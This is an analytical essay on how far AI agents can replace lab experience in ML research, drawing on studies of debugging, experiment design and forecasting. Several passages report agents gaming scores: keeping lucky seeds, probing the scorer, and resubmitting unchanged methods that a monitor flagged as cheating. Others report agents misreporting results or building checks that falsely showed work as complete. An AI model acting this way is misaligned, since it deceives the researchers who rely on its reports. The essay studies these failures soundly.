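The 5.8 percent in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 equals 1.16 problems out of 20. The number is fractional presumably because OpenAI averaged over repeated attempts. The newer GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, but by little more than one problem at most, so their order means little. The more important result is that even the best model nearly always failed, though it had the code and the logs.

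OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-5.6, partly because a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. OpenAI doesn't say how many. If half were impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would still have solved only about 12 percent of the rest. Some problems may have been impossible because the files lacked the decisive fact, which the original team could have found by asking a colleague or starting another training run. In that case, months of experience in the lab would not have helped the model, because it had no way to get the missing fact.

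The low score is also hard to interpret because OpenAI chose problems that had taken its own teams more than a day, even with their experience of the company's systems. A model may fail at such problems because it reasons less well than those teams, rather than because it is new to the company. OpenAI reports no trial of an outside engineer with the same files, which would have helped separate these explanations.

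### What the debugging scores add

The 41 bugs are better evidence because models solve enough of them for progress to show. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5 percent, which was not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41 bugs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

None of these models had worked at OpenAI for months as a person would. The simplest explanation for the rise is that newer models are better in general, including at searching large codebases and using what they contain. Many bugs that looked as if they might require experience with the company's experiments evidently didn't. The argument would be weaker if the newer models had been trained on OpenAI's internal code and records, or on the solutions to these bugs.

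OpenAI roughly estimated how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that GPT-5.5 became less reliable as that time increased. The analysis used a generous standard for success, counting any help that would get the researcher moving again, including a partial explanation of the cause. Longer problems may need more experience of the lab, but they also have more steps at which a model can make a mistake, so this result can't separate the two explanations.

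Six of the tasks closely resemble silent failures. The model being tested has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI model, or a faulty training environment, that researchers found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for these six tasks or separate crashes from silent bugs in the rest, so the 78 percent can't show whether models are catching up equally on both kinds of failure.

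The problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A and Anthropic's crash are closer in difficulty than their results suggest. The crash would normally have taken two to three days to resolve, long enough to qualify for OpenAI-Proof Q&A. But Claude could run new tests on a live system, and each test gave a clear result. The models in OpenAI-Proof Q&A worked from records of past runs and often had no error to reproduce. Claude may also have been a stronger model than the ones that scored 5.8 percent or less.

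The way the cases were chosen also widens the gap between the two results. OpenAI chose problems because they had been hard for people and counted every failure, while Anthropic chose a success to report. Anthropic's example is good evidence that access to a system can replace experience with it when a fault is easy to reproduce. OpenAI's older test shows that code and logs alone were not enough for the models of early 2026 to solve some of the hardest cases.

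Experienced researchers should be better at choosing what to check next, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, such as finding out why a run kept crashing or a model scored badly. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step to be better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

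By OpenAI's standard, Astra is still below the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. It failed on the equivalent of nine of the 41 bugs. Giving those nine to a strong engineer from another company, with the same files and tools, would show whether they require knowledge of OpenAI or just better debugging skills.

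## Designing and running experiments

The 380 came from a mixture the team didn't mean to test, so the team still doesn't know whether more code in the training text helps. A true 20 percent is only three percentage points more code than the old recipe had, so the effect is probably small in either direction.

The team cares about small effects because it hopes to add many of them together. Suppose it would adopt the new recipe for a gain of 0.3 percentage points, or 3 more problems solved in 1,000. To test for that gain, it needs a baseline, controls that rule out other explanations, enough runs to tell a gain from chance, and a budget that covers them.

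### How many runs a fair test takes

The baseline should be the old recipe retrained with the current program, because last spring's score may come from an older version of the benchmark. The control is less obvious. If code takes up three more percentage points of the text, something else has to shrink, and if the program takes all of it from books, a change in the score could come from having fewer books. A third recipe, with fewer books and more web pages, would show how much the books matter.

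For the number of runs, the team first has to decide which errors it can accept. The usual choice is a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, called the significance level, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of the chosen size, called power. The number of runs for each recipe is then roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here d is the gain the team wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores of identical runs typically fall from their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. If s is 0.5 points and d is 0.3:

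n = 2 × 2.8² × (0.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 44

The team's eight earlier runs of the old recipe scored between 398 and 421, which suggests that s is about 0.8 points on its benchmark. A longer benchmark, or an average over several benchmarks, would be less noisy. The table assumes six hours per run on one machine.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per recipe | Time for two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 112 | 56 days |
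| 0.5 points | 44 | 22 days |
| 0.2 points | 7 | 3.5 days |

With so few runs, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, so eight would be safer than seven. Halving the gain the team wants to detect would quadruple the number of runs needed. The drop to 380 was much easier to confirm because 3 points is nearly four standard deviations.

The formula for the number of runs needed is in statistics textbooks, so a model should have learned it in training. The standard deviation between runs, s, is specific to this benchmark and model size, and it determines whether the test takes half a week or two months. But a newcomer can estimate s by training the old recipe several times. Eight runs take two days and give only a rough answer, since the true value could be anywhere from two thirds to twice the estimate. If the estimate is 0.8 points, the test could need anywhere from about 50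 to more than 450 runs per recipe.

### Which facts are local

Noise is one of several local facts that affect the design.

| Local fact | How a newcomer can get it | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How much identical runs differ | Read old logs, or repeat the baseline | Written or discoverable |
| Which benchmarks react to a small change | Score two models that are known to differ slightly | Discoverable |
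| What a run costs | Read the cluster's records, or time a short run | Written or discoverable |
| What colleagues tried without success | Read the logs, ask, or try it again | Written if anybody recorded it, otherwise discoverable while those people are around |
| Whether a small-model result holds in a large model | No cheap check exists | Accumulated judgement |

Unrecorded failures can mislead a newcomer as well as waste her time. If a team tests 20 useless changes at the 5 percent level, the probability that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A newcomer who finds only the success documented has no reason to doubt it, but a colleague who remembers the failures would want to repeat the test.

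Automated research may make it easier to learn which approaches fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that people usually publish only what worked, whereas agents' logs record every failed attempt by default. A later agent or a new employee can search those logs.

### Making training code faster

Some experiments have effects so large that noise hardly matters. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

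A 52-fold speedup cuts an hour-long job to about 70 seconds. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contained. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative. The figure for people covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show what someone could achieve in a month.

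The task needs almost no local knowledge. The model can see the whole system, the score is based on measured running time, and the checks reject most versions that are fast but wrong. Each success also shortens the next test, so the model can run more tests per hour.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem with far more room for ideas. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels training examples, for instance by saying which of two chat replies is better, and gets some of them wrong. The strong model learns from these labels. The researcher has to find a training method that gets the most out of the strong model despite the errors. The score is the share of the gap between the two that the method recovers:

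share recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The "best possible result" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60 percent right, the strong model could get 80 percent, and a method brings the strong model to 70 percent, the method has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents chose their own methods and experiments and shared findings and code. They could submit unlimited predictions for scoring.

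At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents had no more experience of this problem than a newcomer, and because most training runs took under two hours, they could learn from many results.

The agents' approach to testing also seems to have mattered. Agents given a fixed workflow, from idea to plan to code to full training, did worse than agents given none. Without a fixed workflow, the agents ran quick, small experiments to check the assumption behind an idea before starting full training. Wen and colleagues observed this while developing the system and did not confirm it at full scale.

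The agents also found shortcuts. Some trained a method with many random seeds, the starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs differ, then kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the scoring program returned a higher score. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. When agents can request scores without limit, the scores become less trustworthy the longer the agents work, so the 97 percent result needed to be checked on new material.

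*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, which was still double the result for people. The second method tested recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. The method had recovered 78 percent of the gap between the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. If such runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, confirming a gain of that size would take 16 runs per recipe, which is a lot of computing at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the weak signal from asking the model to choose between two replies with a single token, and think a better way of asking might have worked.

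Engineers who had seen many methods move from small models to large ones might have predicted this failure. They could have written down their forecasts before the test. If they had foreseen the result and the agents had not, that would have been good evidence that experience helps.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with people who had worked on the problems before. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one processor. Every attempt began in a fresh session, so the agents relied on a memory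 file, a shared forum and a ranking of all the methods so far.

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that closes 60, 60 and 0 percent of the gap scores zero, where an ordinary average would give 40. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

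In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the best of the 221 methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, covered 26 percent of the distance. For reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success, the best of 44 proposed methods covered 96 percent. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model in all ten cases on a benchmark the agents never saw.

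The human participants were 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, but never saw a score or got a second try. Chen and colleagues then built and tested the methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

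The study compared experienced researchers who got no feedback on their ideas with agents that had feedback but no experience. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 useless methods had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would look about 1.3 points better than the starting model by luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the large gains in this study, but it might explain the order of the top few methods. In a separate audit that used simulated conversations, the winning method for deception did no better than one from the middle of the ranking.

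In a comparison fairer to human experience, Chen and colleagues had agents start 30 new searches from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 without one. The two groups did about equally well once the agents could test and revise. However, all the agents had read a survey of the published literature, which records other people's experience.

Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. A monitoring system and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It understood the statistics, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. Anyone running such a search has to limit repeat submissions or average their scores.

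### How much the choice of measure matters

People designed the measures in these studies, and this was hard. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They also excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 90 percent, because there was too little room for improvement, or below 5 percent, because the model might lack the ability.

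When agents worked against a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions in documents, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2 percent and minus 11.9 percent on two related ones. The method had improved the score without fixing the underlying behaviour. Single benchmarks for refusing harmful requests rewarded models for refusing harmless ones too.

Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, and here their own test was too small to catch moderate damage. It included 200 prompts that measured how well a model follows instructions. For a model that gets 70 percent right, the margin of error is:

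1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points

The check rejected a method only if the margins of error around the old and new scores did not overlap, which required a drop of more than about 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed. Detecting a 3-point drop by the same rule would have taken about 3,600 prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

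Their tests of the search system have a similar weakness. Agents working on sycophancy covered 17.1 percent of the distance without the shared forum and 23.3 percent with it. But each version ran only once in these tests, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than that gap.

### Fast feedback in place of months

In all of these studies, someone else set the goal, a program scored each attempt, and an attempt took minutes or a few hours. These conditions let an agent gain experience quickly. A researcher who tried one method every working day would need about seven months to see 150 results. Five agents saw about that many in two days, and each result went into files that the others could read.

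The files seem to do much of what a person's memory does. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system that keeps its plans, logs and diagnoses of failures in a shared folder. On one prediction task, it completed 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours and made progress in 18 of them. Without the folder, the share of competition-style tasks on which it earned a medal fell by about 32 percentage points, mostly because later refinements went badly. Qin and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when agents carried experience from one half-hour task to the next. Records may therefore help more within a long project than across short ones.

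Quick feedback is not always enough for a model to make progress on a task. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, up to 256 attempts at each of 555 small generated research tasks. It never beat the starting solution on 195 of them, though some of these may have had little room for improvement because a program wrote them. Smaller models trained on records of GPT-5's attempts got better at other research benchmarks. Practice can therefore improve a model's general research skill by changing its weights, but this result is not evidence about local knowledge.

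The evidence that the work depends on skill learned on the job is also stronger for running experiments than for designing them. Wen and colleagues had to exclude their mathematics and coding tests from the main search because agents solved them without using the weak model. They learned how agents game a score by watching it happen, and later teams or models can now read their published account. In open-ended projects, where nobody sets the limits for them, agents also manage time and budgets poorly.

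Slower experiments would take away the agents' main advantage. If each result took a week, 150 results in sequence would take almost three years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this problem in studies of misbehaviour that appears only after an agent has worked for days, and they suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed. Until such a model works, someone has to judge which few experiments are worth the money.

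One result suggests that agents can still make progress with larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65 percent on an audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. But the agent had optimised directly for that audit, so the comparison probably overstates its success.

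Once somebody had set the question and the size of gain that matters, an agent could run the whole test for the team with the data mixture, from measuring the noise and calculating the number of runs to adding the control and reporting the result within the budget. That result would apply to the small model. The large model costs too much to train eight times to see how its scores vary, so even the noise is hard to measure at that scale.

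## Interpreting results and knowing when to stop

Suppose the team's next change to the training text raises the small model's score from 410 to 470. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 6 percentage points is more than seven times the standard deviation between the team's runs. But the new training text may contain some of the benchmark's problems. If so, the model has trained on part of the test, and its score no longer measures how good it is at mathematics. Researchers call this an evaluation leak.

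Even a real gain may be weak evidence for the idea. It may come from removing some of the books in the training data to make room for the new text, or the new text may teach the style of this benchmark without helping on other problems. Once the researcher has judged whether the gain is real and whether it supports the idea, she has to decide whether to continue with a larger run, test a variant, or stop and use the computing time for something else.

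### Why a veteran doubts a result that passes a check

The team has a program that searches the training text for the benchmark's questions. Suppose it catches 80 percent of leaks, because it misses reworded questions, and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound results. The result of 470 passes this check.

A veteran of the team knows that 60 percent of sudden gains here turned out to be leaks. Out of 100 such gains, 60 are leaks, and 12 of those pass the check. Of the 40 sound ones, 38 pass. So 12 of the 50 results that pass are leaks, or 24 percent. A newcomer who assumes that 10 percent of sudden gains are leaks should conclude that the chance is now about 2 percent. For any starting estimate p, the chance of a leak after a pass is:

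(p × 0.20) / (p × 0.20 + (1 − p) × 0.95)

| | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak before the check | 60% | 10% |
| After the result passes | 24% | 2% |
| If the program had flagged it | 96% | 64% |
| After passing a second, independent check | 6% | 0.5% |

The two of them reason equally well from the same evidence, but their different starting estimates change what they should do. Suppose a second check takes a day, and acting on a leaked result wastes 20 days of computing. By the veteran's estimate, the second check saves 0.24 × 0.8 × 20 ≈ 3.8 days on average, so it is worth doing. The newcomer estimates that it saves less than half a day, so she skips it and orders the large run.

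### Whether a log of past incidents would help

The veteran's 60 percent comes from counting past cases, which a team can record. If the log shows 20 sudden gains, 12 of them leaks, a newcomer or a model can start from the same rate. Twenty cases give only a rough rate, somewhere between about 39 and 78 percent, so the chance of a leak after a passed check is between 12 and 43 percent. That is still well above the newcomer's 2 percent, so in this case a short log replaces most of the experience.

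The log also has to include the sudden gains that weren't leaks, because a team that recorded only its leaks would count 12 out of 12. The opposite habit, logging only successes, is a problem in automated research. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), a test of record-keeping for agents, a loop that logged only successful trials lost the records of 43 out of 50. If every trial fails, such a loop leaves an empty log, as if nobody had run anything. Undetected leaks also distort the count. A team that relied only on the search program would record 50 leaks in 100 sudden gains instead of 60.

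The best evidence that records help a model whose weights are frozen comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments on language models that took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each new change would improve the result, either with no records or with records of earlier changes in its context window. Across five research set-ups, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.506 without records to 0.774 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

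In a test of 13 models on one set-up, the weakest model with records had a higher correlation (0.638) than the strongest without them (0.621). Longer reasoning raised the correlation from 0.609 to only 0.648, while records raised it to 0.892 even at the lowest reasoning setting. For this kind of forecast, the models were limited mainly by a lack of information about the set-up.

Forecasting a gain can help a researcher detect a leak, though the two are different tasks. If the log shows that changes like this one usually add about five solved problems, a gain of 60 looks suspicious.

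Records from elsewhere helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 on five set-ups, and they can mislead. In one case, the change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights in training. Similar changes had mostly helped on other set-ups, so a simple statistical method that looked up the nearest past cases predicted a gain of 0.018. The result was a loss of 0.036, because this set-up already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records. A log of leaks could fail in the same way if it didn't describe past gains well enough to show which ones resembled a new gain such as the 470, which is part of what the veteran knows.

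In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict results without any records. They analysed 269 changes to solutions for eight small machine learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes.

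Bansal and colleagues also conclude that models underestimate large changes. On average, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1.2 standard deviations where the real change was 2. Some underestimation is reasonable, since a forecaster who isn't sure should stay closer to the average. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope of the line they fitted would equal the share of variation explained. For Opus 5.5 the slope is 0.61 and the share is 0.49, so its forecasts were, if anything, slightly too far from the average. Because large real gains usually exceed the forecast, a gain larger than the forecast isn't good evidence of a leak by itself.

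### Whether models follow the data

A model also has to revise its conclusions when the evidence requires it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields, from simulating molecules to working out hidden circuits. In 68 percent of the records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71 percent, it never revised a belief. Only 7 percent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

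The problems were about general science, so the agents didn't fail for lack of months in a particular lab. Examples didn't fix their habits either. Ríos-García and colleagues put parts of earlier successful runs into the agents' context windows, but on problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. However, the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, none newer than September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the agents' steps, and an agent may have considered evidence without writing that down.

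They also found that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered, but they compared only two general-purpose ones. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold built for this problem. Without it, the agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses, and never explicitly updated its beliefs. The scaffold made the agent state its confidence before and after each test. The agent began with similar confidence in the hypotheses it later accepted and those it later rejected, and ended with very different confidence in the two groups. So a written procedure can make an agent revise its beliefs, though the agent assigned the confidence levels itself and they may not have been right.

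Zhang and Li (2026) found a different problem in newer models. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, they gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with a dataset that contained enough evidence to answer it. They then removed the evidence for the right answer in one version of the data, for example by deleting the gene in question, and reversed it in another so that the data supported a different answer. They counted a correct answer as evidence-grounded only if the agent also reacted to the removal and changed its answer to match the reversed evidence.

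| Model | Right with the data | Right without any data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway, as the only option left. This happened partly because the agents had to pick one of the options. When Zhang and Li let them answer that the data were insufficient, Claude agents gave the old answer less than half as often after the evidence was gone.

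The failures on reversed data are harder to excuse, because although a biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict textbook knowledge, most of the runs that kept the old answer didn't mention a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, Claude agents followed the reversed data in 93 percent of runs instead of 58, and they were about as accurate on the original data as before. The agents could analyse the data, but what they had learned in training seems to have got in the way.

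This is a particular danger in a lab with an unusual set-up. Suppose published papers report that more code in the training text helps with mathematics, but the team's own runs show that it hurts. A model that behaved as in this test might report the published answer. The study used only 18 biology questions, so it can't show how often this would happen in machine learning research. A team could find out by running the same test on its own logs, with the results swapped and the names of the methods hidden.

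Agents also misreport results they have in front of them. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, along directions that scientists had chosen. In 85 of the 135 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. The strongest agents did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 had 5 such submissions out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol had 3 and GPT-6 Astra had none. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its score. Even so, the count ranged from 0 to 14 per agent, which looks like a difference in ability or care, since all the agents had the same files and none had any experience of the scientists' labs.

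### Choosing the next step in 129 research sessions

Anthropic's test of next steps, mentioned earlier, comes closest to measuring this judgement in a working lab. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, and found a moment in each when the researcher took a detour from which the session later recovered. It showed several Claude models only the work before that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged their answers.

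Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the rise amounts to about 17 moments. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, Anthropic had a model that could see the whole session write "ideal" answers, and it calls their score the practical ceiling. This is a better yardstick than 100 percent because even an answer written with hindsight may not win every comparison.

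The 64 percent does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim so. Take two equally good researchers and look only at moments when one of them chose badly. The other will seem better at most of them. At the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose badly at a share q of all moments, the model would win a share of roughly:

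0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

This is above one half only if q is above 0.68, so researchers would have to make the wrong choice in more than two thirds of their decisions. The calculation is rough because both sets leave out moments when the researcher's choice was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it judged, and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The 20 percent figure shows that it didn't always prefer Claude, but a fair judge might have arrived at 10 percent. Bansal and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in a different task and found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. Researchers could settle the question by judging a sample without knowing which suggestion was whose.

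Hindsight is the more serious weakness. The judge could see how the session had turned out, which made sensible steps that failed look bad and lucky guesses look good. It could see only the result of the researcher's choice and had to predict the result of the model's suggestion, which nobody had carried out. Because most investigations of this kind run on computers, Anthropic could restart some sessions from the chosen moment and try both options.

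The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments under the same conditions. Part of the rise could still come from the judge, if newer models' suggestions are more similar to the judge's own.

The test bears on learning on the job because the models saw only the earlier part of one session and nothing of the researcher's other work. At many of the moments when an experienced person went wrong, that was enough for a model to make a better suggestion. The transcript did include the researcher's own messages, though, which contained some of the researcher's local knowledge. When the researcher chose well, the models usually did worse. They may have lacked facts from outside the session, or they may just have been weaker at this. Anthropic could repeat the test on those 127 moments with the team's logs added. If the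 20 percent rose a lot, the models had been missing written local knowledge.

### Deciding when to stop

Many runs show early on that they aren't worth finishing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can tell. They gave 11 models the first 20 percent of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and some of the code, and asked for the rest of the curve. A forecaster's skill was:

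skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / error from repeating the last value)

A model's skill is the fraction by which its average error is smaller than the error from repeating the last value. If repeating the last value misses by 0.10 on average and a model misses by 0.034, the model's skill is 0.66. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, only slightly above the best curve-fitting program, which scored 0.62 with no information about the experiment. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

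Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error in forecasting loss curves by 39 percent, which is further evidence for keeping logs. General knowledge of training also helped. In one experiment, the two runs in each pair differed by a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead so far worked 46 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run to continue from each group. The chosen runs ended close to the best possible result and used at least a third less training than continuing whichever runs were ahead.

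Models can also adjust their expectations during a session. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had to predict each score before seeing it as they improved a training dataset. Their predictions became more accurate after the first few evaluations.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision, however. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide based on their own projects, that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. Lee and colleagues saw agents give up too soon. In 34 of the 64 working records they read, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of going back. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Agents given whole projects have also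 presented weak negative findings as results.

In 58 of the 64 records, the agent was too easily satisfied with its own checks. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. A person can notice the omission by comparing the list with the plan, without knowledge of any particular lab.

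A lab's own history helps its researchers judge when a poor start is normal. For small models, the team can put dozens of related runs in a language model's prompt, and Wang and Zhao's experiments suggest that the model would make good use of them without further training. For its largest models, the lab has only a few related runs. A veteran who watched them may remember things that nobody logged, but her base rates rest on the same few cases.

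## Choosing which directions to pursue

The team has corrected its records of the 380, and one machine is free. The team has proposals to finish the original idea by testing a true 20 percent share of code, or to write a filter that removes low-quality web pages from the training text. The table compares the two proposals, using the earlier formula for the number of runs and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The chances of success are the team's guesses.

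| | True 20 percent code | Filter for web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the team hopes for | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| Runs per recipe | 112 | 10 |
| Time needed | 56 days | 15 days, 10 of them to write the filter |
| Chance of the gain | 30% | 20% |
| Expected gain per day | 0.0016 points | 0.013 points |

On these numbers, the filter is worth about eight times as much per day as the code test. The code test would be the better choice only if the filter's chance of success were below about 2 percent, so the team can choose correctly even if its estimate of that chance is far off. If both proposals took 15 days and promised 1 point, the choice would depend entirely on the guesses of 30 and 20 percent.

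Guesses like these come from research taste, the skill of telling in advance which questions and ideas will be worth the work. It includes noticing problems that matter, thinking of approaches that might solve them, and forecasting which approach will do better. The table helps only with forecasting. It doesn't show whether school mathematics is worth improving or whether there is a better idea than these two.

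### Where people get research taste

The most direct source is the outcome of one's own projects, but it can take months or years to arrive and can mislead. If the team had not traced the 380 to the mixing program, it would have concluded that more code hurts mathematics, when it had actually tested a different mixture.

A mentor can judge an idea in minutes. Researchers who train newcomers often tell them to predict the mentor's answer before asking, and to find out why whenever they are wrong. The newcomer then gets feedback every week on choices whose results she won't see for a year, though she also picks up her mentor's mistakes.

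Reading papers exposes a researcher to many more projects than any mentor can. A reader can cover a paper's results, guess them, then check. But most papers report successes, so a reader sees few of the ideas that failed, and papers rarely explain why their authors chose one project over another.

Running many small experiments gives a researcher the quickest feedback on her forecasts. If she writes down a prediction before each experiment and is right 60 percent of the time, it takes about 190 predictions to tell her accuracy apart from coin-flipping, which is less than five months' work at ten experiments a week. This feedback teaches her more about what happens in small experiments than about whether their questions were worth asking.

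### Why outcomes teach slowly

Suppose 30 percent of one researcher's projects succeed and 20 percent of another's do. If each finishes a dozen a year, the better one has 3.6 successes a year and the other 2.4. That is half as many again, which any lab would care about. The number of projects needed from each to detect the difference, with a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, is:

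n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

A researcher who wanted to know whether a new way of choosing projects works better than her old one would need 290 projects with each. At a dozen projects a year, that would take 24 years per method, or 48 in total. Even if she knew that her old success rate was exactly 20 percent, she would need about 137 projects with the new method, which would take 11 years, and both she and her field would change in that time.

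It takes only about 20 projects at each rate to tell a 60 percent success rate from a 20 percent one. So over a career, a researcher can learn from her outcomes whether her choices of direction are very good or very bad, but those outcomes can't do much to help her improve from 20 to 30 percent.

People may learn taste from more than whether projects succeed or fail. A failed project can show which assumption was wrong, how close the result came, and which early sign the researcher ignored. Mentors and colleagues add their own explanations. A model could learn from the same material if somebody wrote it down, but much of it is conversation.

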